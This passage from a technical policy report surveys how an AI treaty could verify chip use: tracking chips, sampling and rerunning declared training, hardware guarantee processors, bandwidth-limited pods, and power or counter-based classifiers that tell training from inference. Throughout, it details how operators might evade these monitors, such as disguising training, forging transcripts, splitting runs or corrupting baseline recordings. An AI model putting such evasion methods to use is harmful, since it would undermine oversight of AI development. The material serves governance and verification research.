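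Tracking new chips from the factory would remove most of the need to search for them. If the tracking succeeded, Koopmanschap and Barten point out, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began. The hardest part of that search would be finding the roughly one million chips that may now be unaccounted for, since they could fill more than 60,000 clusters of 16 chips.

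### Large clusters that only run models

A site with 20,000 H100s would exceed every limit in the table of proposals except the highest, even if it were used all year only to answer customers' questions. That suits the American rule, which is meant to limit running advanced models as well as training them. In a treaty that bans only training, an absolute limit on a site's capacity would also shut down services the treaty was meant to allow.

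Scher and colleagues avoid this by using capacity to decide which chips to monitor. Clusters above their limit could keep operating in declared facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. The inspectors would first check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

Monitors would have to look closely at how operators use their chips. Ten thousand H100s at 40 percent utilization could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, and the treaty's ban on training begins at less than 1 percent of that. An operator could use 99 percent of the year's computing to serve customers and still complete a prohibited training run with the rest.

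## Monitoring by workload

Workload monitoring means observing what chips are doing, above all whether they are training a model. An agreement must first define training precisely enough for an inspector to recognize it.

### What counts as a training workload

In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimizes an AI's parameters "using gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Their examples include pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The words "or other" extend the definition to methods that take only forward passes, such as changing a model's parameters at random and keeping the changes that help. Prompting a model is not training under this definition, because it doesn't change the parameters.

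Fine-tuning clearly falls within the definition. The treaty treats any further training of a model that existed before the agreement as "post-training" and bans it above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models. Many of these models are free to download, so a treaty can't stop people from running them, but it may be able to prevent large modifications.

Reinforcement learning is also on the treaty's list, but the definition leaves unclear whether it covers the chips that generate rollouts. Suppose a developer generates ten rollouts for each one it trains on, so that generation takes 77 percent of the FLOP. If only the updates counted toward the limit of 10²³ FLOP, the developer could use 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP in total. Counting the rollouts as well, as Ord does when interpreting the EU's threshold, would keep the total within 10²³ FLOP.

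A plain reading of the definition excludes synthetic data generation, because the model generating the text doesn't change and the model that will be trained on it may not exist yet. However, the treaty lists data generation among the AI development methods it controls, so inspectors could object to a developer's data when they review a proposed training run. The FLOP used to generate the data would probably still not count toward the limit.

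Teaching a neural network to forecast the weather counts as training and running a climate simulation does not, though both consist of arithmetic on the same chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for verifying training rules, found no straightforward way to distinguish the two on the chip itself and concluded that some chips would need an exemption until someone found a way. Scher and colleagues propose letting inspectors restrict the number formats that chips can use. Many simulations need 64-bit numbers, and a chip limited to that format would train models very slowly.

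For an inspector, the most useful test is whether a chip calculates parameter updates or sends its outputs to a computation that does.

### What cloud companies already know

Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which keep records for billing and maintenance. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposes using these companies as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as governments require banks to keep records and verify identities to prevent money laundering. It argues that a cloud company can use information it mostly already has to work out what type of workload a customer is running and how much compute the customer has used, without reading the customer's code.

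The records cover the number and type of chips, how long the customer used them, how they are networked, and how much power and network capacity they use. If a customer rents 5,000 H100s in one connected block for 90 days and the chips exchange large amounts of data around the clock, the workload looks like pre-training. At 40 percent utilization, it would use about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A chatbot service would have more traffic with the outside world, and its load would rise and fall over the day. The records can't show which data a model trained on or whether the developer ran a safety test. Heim and colleagues say that checking such details would currently require access to the customer's code and data.

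Cloud companies are less useful as monitors when they are also AI developers, as Google is. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal use of its own chips, but the company would be reporting on itself. In a treaty, a cloud company might answer to the government that other members suspect of cheating. Cloud companies' records are therefore better suited to domestic regulation, or to export rules like the US exception for recommender systems, than to verification between rival states.

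### Declaring, sampling and rerunning

Shavit's design is meant to work even if the operator is a hostile government. It assumes that the operator will cheat only if it can still appear to comply. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Governments keep a directory of AI chips and their owners, so that inspectors know which chips exist.
2. At random moments, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip, copies the model parameters in its memory and calculates a hash of the copy. A hash is a short code that identifies data without revealing it. The operator keeps the copy, while the hash stays on the chip or goes to a server that the verifier trusts.
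3. The operator saves a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings, the random seed and regular checkpoints (copies of the whole model). It gives the verifier hashes of the transcript.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
5. The operator identifies the declared run that produced each snapshot.
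6. On a separate cluster that both sides trust, the verifier starts from one checkpoint and repeats the training up to the next. The result should be almost identical to the checkpoint that the operator declared.
7. Programs on the same cluster read the transcript and report only whether the run followed the rules.

The snapshots have to be taken at random times, because an operator who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each one. The verifier reruns only short segments, since repeating everything would take as much compute as the original training. The match in step 6 is approximate because small numerical differences build up even when the same chips repeat the same work. The test is ‖W − W′‖ < ε, where W is the declared checkpoint, W′ is the rerun's result and ε is the verifier's tolerance.

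### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one chip with an incriminating snapshot. For a run that lasts as long as the interval between inspections, Shavit's formula amounts to:

q = (chips in the run / all chips) × (1 − e^(−fT))

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

Here q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds an incriminating snapshot, f is the average number of snapshots per day, T is the length of the run in days, and s is the number of chips that inspectors must sample to catch the run with probability p.

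Suppose an operator has 100,000 H100s and uses some of them to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. Shavit cautiously assumes perfect utilization, so the run needs only 386 chips. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 percent of those chips will have at least one. About 0.37 percent of the operator's chips will then hold a snapshot from the run, so inspectors need to sample 627 chips a month for a 90 percent chance of catching it. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, they would need only six.

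A snapshot is incriminating only if the chip took it after the run passed the legal limit. These numbers therefore apply to a run that continues past the limit until it has performed twice the permitted computation.

The number of inspectors needed worldwide depends heavily on the compute limit. Shavit estimated that catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require many more. For the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counts, treating each as an H100, the formula gives about 1.5 million samples a year, or 1,500 inspectors. That is more than five times as many as the nuclear agency had, though employing them would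 still cost little compared with the chips.

### Forged transcripts and missing hours

The rerun is less certain to work than the sampling. Shavit adapted it from "proof of learning", a method for proving who trained a model, and researchers have since found ways to forge evidence that passes the original method's checks. A treaty needs a stronger version, because a government that knows the true transcript might spend more on a forgery than it spent on training. Nobody has yet produced a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

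Some forgeries are easy to prevent. An operator might present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended, so Shavit would require every run to start from random numbers that the verifier can reproduce. Operators could also commit to their training data before they know when the snapshots will happen. This doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist until the model generates them. But the snapshots should help expose rollout chips, since the parameters on those chips keep changing, while a chip that serves customers may hold the same model for weeks.

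The verifier also has to check for work that the operator didn't declare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "compute accounting", in which the verifier adds up the declared work and compares it with an estimate of the site's total work, based on measurements such as power use. If the two match closely enough, any undeclared work is too small to violate the agreement.

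How closely declared and actual computing must match depends on the limit. For a site with 10,000 H100s, 10²⁴ FLOP is less than 1 percent of a year's computing, so the two figures would have to match to within 1 percent. Ordinary engineering choices cause larger discrepancies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, because they recalculated some results to save memory. An operator could falsely claim to have done this and use the difference for something else. Accounting is much more promising for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, because a run of that size would take up 80 percent of the site's computing for the year.

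### Chips that report or restrict their own use

A chip with suitable security hardware could do much of this work itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the "guarantee processor". Everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could count operations and sign statements about them. Processors on many chips could combine their counts to prove that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the signing keys and could also permanently disable the chip.

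The same hardware could enforce rules as well as report on compliance. It might require a current license to run, or block any training run above a limit. Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter version in which chips run only code that an international authority has approved, such as inference with one particular model on one type of server. States are likely to object more to enforcement than to reporting, because enforcement would let outsiders switch off their computers. Petrie and colleagues leave open whether the rules would be set by the chip's owner, a group of governments, or someone else.

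Today's chips have some of the parts. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations and data transfers, but Ansari considers these counters the weakest basis for monitoring. Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and operators can access them through the firmware. A purpose-built enclosure would be harder to defeat. Ansari argues that a government laboratory could break into individual chips but not, realistically, into thousands, and that a hidden flaw added during design or manufacturing is the bigger danger. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security.

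### Hardware that can serve but not train

Inspectors wouldn't need to classify every workload if the hardware could run models but couldn't train large ones. One way is to build chips that are very inefficient at training, which Scher and Thiergart think could take one to four years. A quicker option is to limit the bandwidth between groups of existing chips.

Under this proposal, an operator divides a data center into "pods" of, say, 128 chips. Chips within a pod communicate at full speed, but each pod has only a slow connection to anything outside it. This has little effect on a chatbot, because each pod can hold a complete copy of the model and answer its own users. In conventional large-scale training, by contrast, the pods must combine their gradients over these slow connections after every step.

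Scher and Thiergart work through an example with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. Its gradients take up about 812 GB at two bytes each, and a training step takes 6.2 seconds, so each pod must send and receive 131 GB per second. A pod that reads users' prompts at full speed needs about 85 KB per second, because a token takes only 17 bits. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

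Newer training methods reduce this gap. Pods can combine their results less often, as in Ant Group's method, and compress what they send. Scher and Thiergart estimate that each technique could reduce communication about a hundredfold, which would bring the requirement for training down to 13.1 MB per second, only about 150 times what inference needs. They suggest a limit of 125 KB per second, which would still make distributed training take roughly 100 times as long as it would with a fast connection. A looser limit would accomplish little. Ansari mentions a proposal to restrict communication outside a pod to 1 GB per second, which is 76 times what these methods would need even if the limit applied to the whole pod.

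Splitting the model's layers between pods doesn't get around the limit either. The pods would then exchange the intermediate results for each token instead of gradients, but those results are much larger than the token itself. Scher and Thiergart calculate that even with hundredfold compression, training would be about 2,000 times slower than it was for Llama.

Inspectors could check such limits with cameras and visits, without seeing the operator's code. They would have to rule out hidden connections, since a 5G phone can transfer data fast enough for distributed training. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The limit would also hinder legitimate users. It might prevent a service from generating images or video, and loading the Llama model into a pod would take 75 days. Operators would need a switch that allowed full speed occasionally,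 perhaps once every 48 hours. Pods could use that time to combine their training results, but they would have trained separately for about 28,000 steps by then. The experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite went up to 500 steps, at which point the larger of two models lost some performance.

A single pod can still train a model by itself. At 40 percent utilization, 128 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 228 days. Bandwidth limits on pods of this size could therefore help enforce a ban at 10²⁶ FLOP, but Scher and colleagues' treaty would need smaller pods. A pod of 16 H100s would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and could still run the Llama model, though less efficiently.

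The limits would also hinder reinforcement learning that spreads rollouts over many pods. Even if each update sent only the changed parameters, as in Gao and colleagues' ROSE system, sending 5 percent of a model the size of Llama (about 40 GB) would take nearly four days at 125 KB per second. Generating synthetic data would be as easy as serving customers, since the only output is text. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that bandwidth limits would lose much of their value if generating training data became most of the cost of developing a model.

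Scher and colleagues' treaty would restrict research on distributed training because such research makes it easier to train a model outside monitored facilities. Ansari reports that startups have already used decentralized methods to pre-train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. The treaty's verification system would thus depend partly on stopping research that companies have commercial reasons to pursue.

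### The case for watching workloads

Workload monitoring targets the activity that a treaty is meant to stop and leaves other uses of the same chips alone. Scher and colleagues see this as a reason for countries to join the treaty they propose, since members could keep using their AI chips under supervision.

Monitoring by workload could also make export controls more selective. Baker and colleagues point out that US controls block harmless uses of chips along with military ones. If the United States could verify how buyers used its chips, it might be able to sell more of them without giving up its security aims.

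### Objections

Because the operator controls the software, Scher and Thiergart think it could disguise training from many outside measurements by making it about 20 percent slower, a delay a government could easily accept. They suggest giving temporary access to the code to inspectors, who would record the chips' normal power use and network traffic during approved work. Later activity would have to match that record. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes tests of this approach, along with a classifier that was 97 percent accurate at telling training from other work on unfamiliar kinds of model. Matching a specific record is harder than hiding signs of training, but an operator might corrupt the record by secretly training a model while the inspectors make it.

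Equipment outside the operator's control can provide further evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures all traffic between a data center and the outside world, so that a verifier can check any part of it later. The device would make it harder to take a secretly trained model out of the data center, but it would not directly prevent the training.

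A government could also divide a training run among several companies, each contributing a small share of its chips. An audit of one company would then be unlikely to find the run. Shavit proposes sampling all the world's chips as if they had one owner, which is practical only for the largest runs. Network traffic might show that the pieces belong together, but Ansari notes that one distributed run, INTELLECT-1, synchronized only once every 38 minutes.

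The need for secrecy may be harder to deal with than cheating. A transcript contains a company's data, code and model, which a government might guard as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons. Hashes reveal nothing by themselves, but a rerun needs the real files, so both sides must trust the cluster that performs it. Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace the rerun, but Shavit found them far too inefficient for large-scale training. Power measurements and bandwidth limits reveal much less and may be easier for rival governments to accept.

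Military and intelligence data centers are the hardest case. Scher and colleagues would allow lighter physical inspection there, with more automated checks, and admit that other members might consider this unfair. Lighter inspection would also give a government an obvious place to hide a training run.

Privacy becomes a larger concern if a treaty restricts what people may do with existing models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers applying automated filters to all prompts and outputs to detect banned research. Many AI companies already filter for other prohibited uses, so adding another filter would be fairly easy, but it would be much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the filters cover every prompt and output.

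Finally, most of the technology is not ready. Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of each mechanism and estimated how long it would take to develop, while Ansari rated how close each was to use in April 2026:

| Mechanism | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Records of chip use | High, under 1 year | Deployable now, for cloud companies' records |
| Identifying workloads from outside measurements | Medium to high, under 2 years | Deployable now if operators cooperate; near-term if they don't |
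| Rerunning samples of declared work | Medium, 1–5 years | Needs research and development |
| Guarantee processors | Medium, 2–5 years | Needs research and development |
| Bandwidth limits | High, under 2 years | Near-term with outside equipment; speculative if built into chips |

The methods closest to use either depend on the operator's cooperation or, like bandwidth limits, could lose their value as training methods change. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no significant progress on secure chip mechanisms since a 2024 report estimated that these would take two to five years to develop.

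Governments could make up for some of this by giving inspectors more access. Inspectors who could read all the code running on a site's chips would need little new technology, but few governments would want to let a rival see that much. If the available methods can't provide enough assurance, the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require the operator to turn the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

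## Experiments on telling training from inference

Inspectors can identify workloads from outside measurements only if training has physical effects that inference lacks and those effects remain detectable when an operator tries to hide them. Researchers tested both conditions in 2026, using sensors ranging from a chip's own counters to a simulated power meter for a whole data center.

### The physical traces of training

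When chips train a model together, they all calculate gradients at the same time and then all exchange them. Their power draw rises during the calculation and falls during the exchange, so a large training run causes regular swings in electricity demand. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) relies on published measurements in which this cycle repeats about once a second. Calculation takes up 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, and power drops by about 30 percent during the exchange. The swings of thousands of chips add up, and data center and grid operators already treat them as an engineering problem.

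Inference can have a steady rhythm, though it usually doesn't, because users' requests arrive at irregular times and differ in length. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) contains GPU power readings, taken every tenth of a second, from 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs. When the server always had the same number of requests in progress, they tended to start and finish together, and the power draw then repeated regularly, with a period close to the time one request took.

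The backward pass also shows up in power measurements. In Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning recordings, the forward pass appears as a short burst of high power and the backward pass as a longer, more variable one. Inference instead produces a short burst for prefill, then a longer stretch of lower power for decode. Because the backward pass requires extra arithmetic, training uses roughly three times as much energy per token as inference, and an operator can't avoid this without training less. But a busy chatbot can use just as much energy by processing three times as many tokens, so high energy use doesn't prove that a chip is training.

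*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that the clearest sign of training on a single chip is the optimizer update, a step that inference doesn't have. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of the update, so the chip briefly draws less current.

A detector has to look at how a chip's readings change over time, because a snapshot of how hard the chip is working isn't enough to tell training from inference. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran models on an H100 in 286 ways that involved no training. In 101 of them (35 percent), the number of operations per byte of memory traffic fell within the range typical of training. Some prefill workloads matched training almost exactly.

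### Counters built into the chip

Rahman and Tajdari read nine of the counters in Nvidia's GPUs once a second: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the link to the host computer. Reading them doesn't noticeably slow the workload, and it reveals nothing about the model's parameters or training data.

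Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 were training runs and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. They divided the readings into 30-second windows, calculated 166 statistics for each window, and used them to build a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees. They tested it only on runs they had not used to build it.

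The classifier labeled 98.2 percent of the windows correctly. It recognized 98.9 percent of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others as training (its false-positive rate). Shortening the windows to five seconds barely changed its accuracy.

Results from one kind of GPU don't always carry over to another. Classifiers built with data from one data-center GPU stayed above 90 percent accuracy on other data-center GPUs. But those built with data from a single consumer card were often right less than half the time on data-center chips, which is worse than chance. Collecting data from varied hardware solves this problem. When Rahman and Tajdari built the classifier with data from eight of the nine GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was above 99 percent every time.

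When the classifier had examples of a disguise, it caught every kind that Rahman and Tajdari tried. Without examples, detection fell to an average of 43 percent in the hardest case, though they argue that the disguise would be prohibitively expensive for the operator of a frontier model. An inspector can't count on having examples, so the 43 percent figure is more relevant to a treaty.

All these results assume that the operator can't tamper with the counters. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that a working system would need a protected path from the counters to the monitor, digitally signed readings, and monitoring software that the operator can't replace. These protections matter less when a cloud company monitors a customer, since the company controls the machine.

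An ordinary electricity meter can partly check the data a GPU reports. In 49 runs on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug. For ordinary workloads, power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for each additional watt the GPU reported. Such a meter could expose large false claims about power, but not false claims about memory use or clock speed.

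### How many alarms would be correct

A false-positive rate of 3 percent can still produce mostly false alarms if training is rare. Suppose a monitor tests 10,000 jobs once each and 1 percent of them are training:

- 100 training jobs × 98.9% ≈ 99 correct alarms
- 9,900 other jobs × 3.06% ≈ 303 false alarms

Only 99 of the 402 alarms, or about 25 percent, are correct. In general:

share of alarms that are correct = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

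Here r is the recall, f is the false-positive rate and p is the share of jobs that are training. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 97.4 percent of the alarms were correct, because 62 percent of the runs were training. With the same classifier, a much smaller share of alarms would be correct in a fleet that mostly runs inference for customers.

The 3.06 percent false-alarm rate applies to each 30-second window. A day contains 2,880 windows, so a chip doing only permitted work would set off about 88 false alarms a day.

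Inspectors could wait for a second positive test before acting. The last column of this table shows how much that would help if the two tests' errors were independent.

| Share of jobs that are training | Correct alarms, one test | Correct alarms, two positive tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 99% |
| 1% | 25% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 51% |

Real tests would probably not be independent. A service that summarizes long documents does a lot of prefill, and if it looks like training in one window, it will probably look like training in the next. Inspectors could also set a stricter threshold for raising an alarm, but in practice they would then miss more training. For 90 percent of alarms to be correct when 1 percent of jobs are training, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.11 percent with no loss of recall.

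The tolerable number of false alarms depends on how the alarms are used. A cloud company can easily check its records or ask the customer about an alarm. A treaty body could hardly accuse a government of cheating when three out of four alarms are false, but it could use the alarms to choose which declared jobs to rerun.

### A probe on the power cable

An inspector who distrusts the chip's counters can instead measure the current the chip draws. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the probe's signal about ten million times a second. The probe senses the magnetic field around the cables, which varies with the current.

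The experiment used 930 ordinary five-second recordings of 17 open language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Of these recordings, 510 were of training, 170 of inference and 250 of other work. The classifier first separated AI work from other work, then training from inference. Its accuracy across the three classes was 97 percent on language models it had not been trained on. Always answering "training" would have been right 54.8 percent of the time.

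The method may not need such an expensive instrument. Almost all the signal from AI work was below 20,000 cycles per second. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only to 95 percent.

They also wrote a separate rule that searches a recording for the brief dip in current during an optimizer update. In the hardest case, deliberate disguise reduced detection to between 48 and 88 percent without this rule, but detection was 98 percent or more with it. The disguises also reduced the operator's training speed by 28 to 69 percent. These results suggest that the update is harder to hide than the other traces, at least from a fast probe close to the chip.

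In all of the inference recordings, the model only processed prompts (prefill) and never generated text (decode). This made the test demanding in one respect, since prefill is the part of inference that most resembles training. But it provides little evidence about decode, which takes up much of a chatbot's working time.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* later found a more serious problem with prefill, the processing of prompts. It applied Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers to recordings of a much smaller model, with 168 million parameters, on another H200 setup. The version that had learned from disguised training runs labeled all prefill as training. The version that had learned only from ordinary recordings made this mistake 2.4 percent of the time, but it completely missed one of the hidden training runs. The two experiments used different sampling rates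 and filters, which could explain some of the failure. Even so, an inspector couldn't safely use one laboratory's classifier elsewhere without retesting it.

The same experiment tested Scher and Thiergart's suggestion of matching a chip's activity against recordings of declared work. Its monitor learned only from prefill, decode and idling, not from training. The whole set of recordings covered 23.4 hours. During a day of testing, the monitor caught all 188 complete episodes of hidden training, which lasted from about five seconds to four minutes. It typically raised the alarm after three seconds, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

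That false-alarm figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated text for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no false alarms while the chip was generating text, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as six an hour. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the disguised training in the experiment, but the disguises were not designed to defeat this monitor, and the experiment did not measure what they would cost an operator.

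An alarm from this kind of monitor means only that the work is undeclared. The monitor also stayed in alarm almost all the time when the chip ran ordinary programs unrelated to AI. Such a monitor could suit a treaty that requires operators to declare all their work, but it would be a nuisance in a public cloud, where customers are always starting new kinds of work.

The method also depends on good recordings of the declared work. When the recordings covered only about four minutes of one day, the monitor flagged 29 percent of the same declared text generation on other days. Recording over several days helped. A more dangerous mistake was to use idle recordings to set the alarm threshold but leave them out of the data that defined normal work. Idling then looked so unusual that the threshold was set too high. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so there was no sign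 that it had stopped working. Inspectors could catch this error by running known training on the chip. The faulty monitor flagged only 0.17 percent of it, while the working one flagged all of it.

### A power meter for a whole data center

Putting a probe on every chip in a data center would take a lot of equipment and access. Kimpson and colleagues asked whether a single meter on the building's electricity supply could detect a large training run. They had no power recordings from a real data center of this kind, so they simulated the recordings. Their model of power use during training came from earlier research on power grids, but they had to design the model for inference themselves and have not checked it against measured data.

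Their method looks for the rhythm of training and follows it as it changes speed:

1. The meter records power 20 times a second for five minutes.
2. A program divides the recording into overlapping 16-second frames and measures the strength of each frequency from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second.
3. It compares each frequency with the median strength in the same frame.
4. It finds the path from frame to frame that stays on strong frequencies without jumping around much.
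5. It raises an alarm if the path's score is above a threshold.

The score is:

V = (ΣL − λΣ|Δk|) / N

L is the logarithm of the chosen frequency's strength divided by the median, Δk is the number of frequency steps the path moves between consecutive frames, λ is the penalty for each step, and N is the number of frames. A training run that gradually slows down still gets a high score because the path can follow it. A chatbot service's changing power draw gets a low score because no frequency stays strong for long.

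Tracking the rhythm matters because it can change during a training run. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so overheating or a congested network can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours. In the simulations, a simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of steady runs, but only 59 percent when the rhythm drifted slightly and 23 percent when it drifted more. The tracking method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs at every level of drift, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

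A modest meter is enough, but it needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When readings were averaged over a full second, detection fell to 32 percent, because each average covered about one complete cycle and canceled out the rise and fall.

A 1 percent false-alarm rate for each five-minute recording would mean almost three false alarms a day at a compliant site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from a whole day, using a test designed to give a false alarm at only one compliant site in a thousand. The strongest disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings, but the day-long test still detected 87 percent of the disguised runs. In experiments with a 30-million-parameter model, the disguise required 93 percent more compute, though the figure might be quite different for a frontier model.

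Classifiers that detect training from power draw can mistake other loads for it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five non-training loads, and their classifiers flagged each one as training at least 97 percent of the time. The loads included a non-AI program that worked in similar cycles, a chip's own power controller, and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. Inspectors could keep a list of known signals at each site to help them recognize false alarms. A faster meter wouldn't solve the problem in general, because two loads that draw exactly the same power produce the same readings on any meter.

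A treaty might also allow small fine-tuning runs, which have their own periodic pattern, so inspectors would need to know how large a run was. Power readings are poor evidence of size because the energy needed for one operation varies with the number format and other settings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates that a power record from A100s could not by itself rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared format.

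### Timing tests for chips that nobody trusts

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues considered a case in which the inspector can trust neither the chip nor the computer that controls it in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (February 2026). In their method, the inspector sends the chip a puzzle and measures how long the answer takes, without using the chip's counters. If the chip is busy with other work, the answer arrives late.

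Three of the puzzles use different parts of the chip. One is a search that can be run in parallel, one is a calculation whose steps must happen in order, and one uses matrix multiplication. The puzzles took longer when a language model was running on the same chip, and larger models generally caused longer delays. But repeating the puzzles continuously uses power and slows legitimate work.

The fourth test checks the chip's memory. The researchers filled 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data and asked questions that the chip could answer quickly only if the data were still there. When the data were in the host computer's memory instead, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. Loading a language model with 72 billion parameters pushed some of the data out of the chip's memory and caused a visible delay. The test needs little computing time, but a working service would have to give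 up most of its memory, so the test might be better suited to chips that an operator declares idle.

None of these tests can distinguish training from inference. Monfared and colleagues ran the puzzles alongside inference but not alongside training, and they did not calculate how often the tests would be wrong. They also did not determine how much deliberate disguise would reduce detection or what it would cost. An inspector could use their method to find out that a supposedly idle chip is busy, but would need another method to establish what the chip is doing.

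### Untested chips, workloads and clusters

No study tested a detector on a large real cluster. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one server, and both experiments with current probes used a single GPU, whereas a frontier training run needs tens of thousands. Detection may be easier at that scale, because chips that train together have to exchange a lot of data. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread over several GPUs, which was better than its results on single GPUs.

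However, large runs may cycle more slowly than the simulated ones. Llama 3.1 405B's training steps took 6.2 seconds each, or 0.16 cycles per second, which is well below the range that Kimpson and colleagues searched. Their method might still detect shorter cycles within each step. Otherwise, inspectors would have to search lower frequencies and use longer frames, which Kimpson and colleagues say is possible. Real data centers also serve many models to many users at once, which Rahman and Tajdari did not test. The monitor that learns from declared work has been tried with only one small model.

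There is almost no evidence on purpose-built inference chips. Rahman and Tajdari tested only Nvidia GPUs and did not include the H20, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia. Monfared and colleagues came closest by using the T4, an older GPU that Nvidia marketed largely for inference, but they didn't try to detect training on it.

The H20 could be harder to monitor than the H100. It needs far fewer simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic circuits busy during decode, so the difference in power between decode and training would probably be smaller. The optimizer update would also take up a smaller share of each training step, because the H20 does multiplications more slowly but still has fast memory. Inspectors would need measurements of these effects before relying on an existing classifier for H20s.

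The largest gap is reinforcement learning, since none of the studies recorded chips generating rollouts for a model in training. Such chips made up most of the fleet that trained Beam, and even a perfect detector of backward passes and optimizer updates would classify them as doing inference. Ansari warns that workload classification depends on training and inference having distinct signatures, and that the difference may fade as the two converge.

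Rollouts might have their own rhythm in simpler systems that start a whole batch at once, as with the requests in Wang and colleagues' recordings. But a company processing documents in large batches could produce a similar rhythm, so inspectors would probably still need other evidence, such as the repeated arrival of new parameters.

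## Monitoring by cumulative training compute

Under rules based on cumulative training compute, a developer adds up the FLOP it used to make a model, and duties or prohibitions apply above a set total. These rules rely on the developer, which knows how many rollouts it generated and what it did with them even if an outside instrument can't tell those rollouts from answers to customers. The rules also have to specify which operations count, where one model ends and the next begins, and how to count operations on numbers of different bit lengths. Existing laws answer these questions differently or leave them open.

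### Thresholds in law and in the treaty draft

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed definition of cumulative training compute. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and its preamble counts compute used for any work meant to improve the model before release, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these provisions. They are not binding on developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

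The guidelines also set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. A model trained with more compute than that normally counts as "general-purpose" if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its developer has to document it. The Commission chose 10²³ as the typical training compute for a model with a billion parameters, but the amount of training data matters just as much. One of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold.

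A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. It can seek an exemption by arguing that the model is not among the most advanced, but not by citing planned safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes that the Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, began on August 2, 2026.

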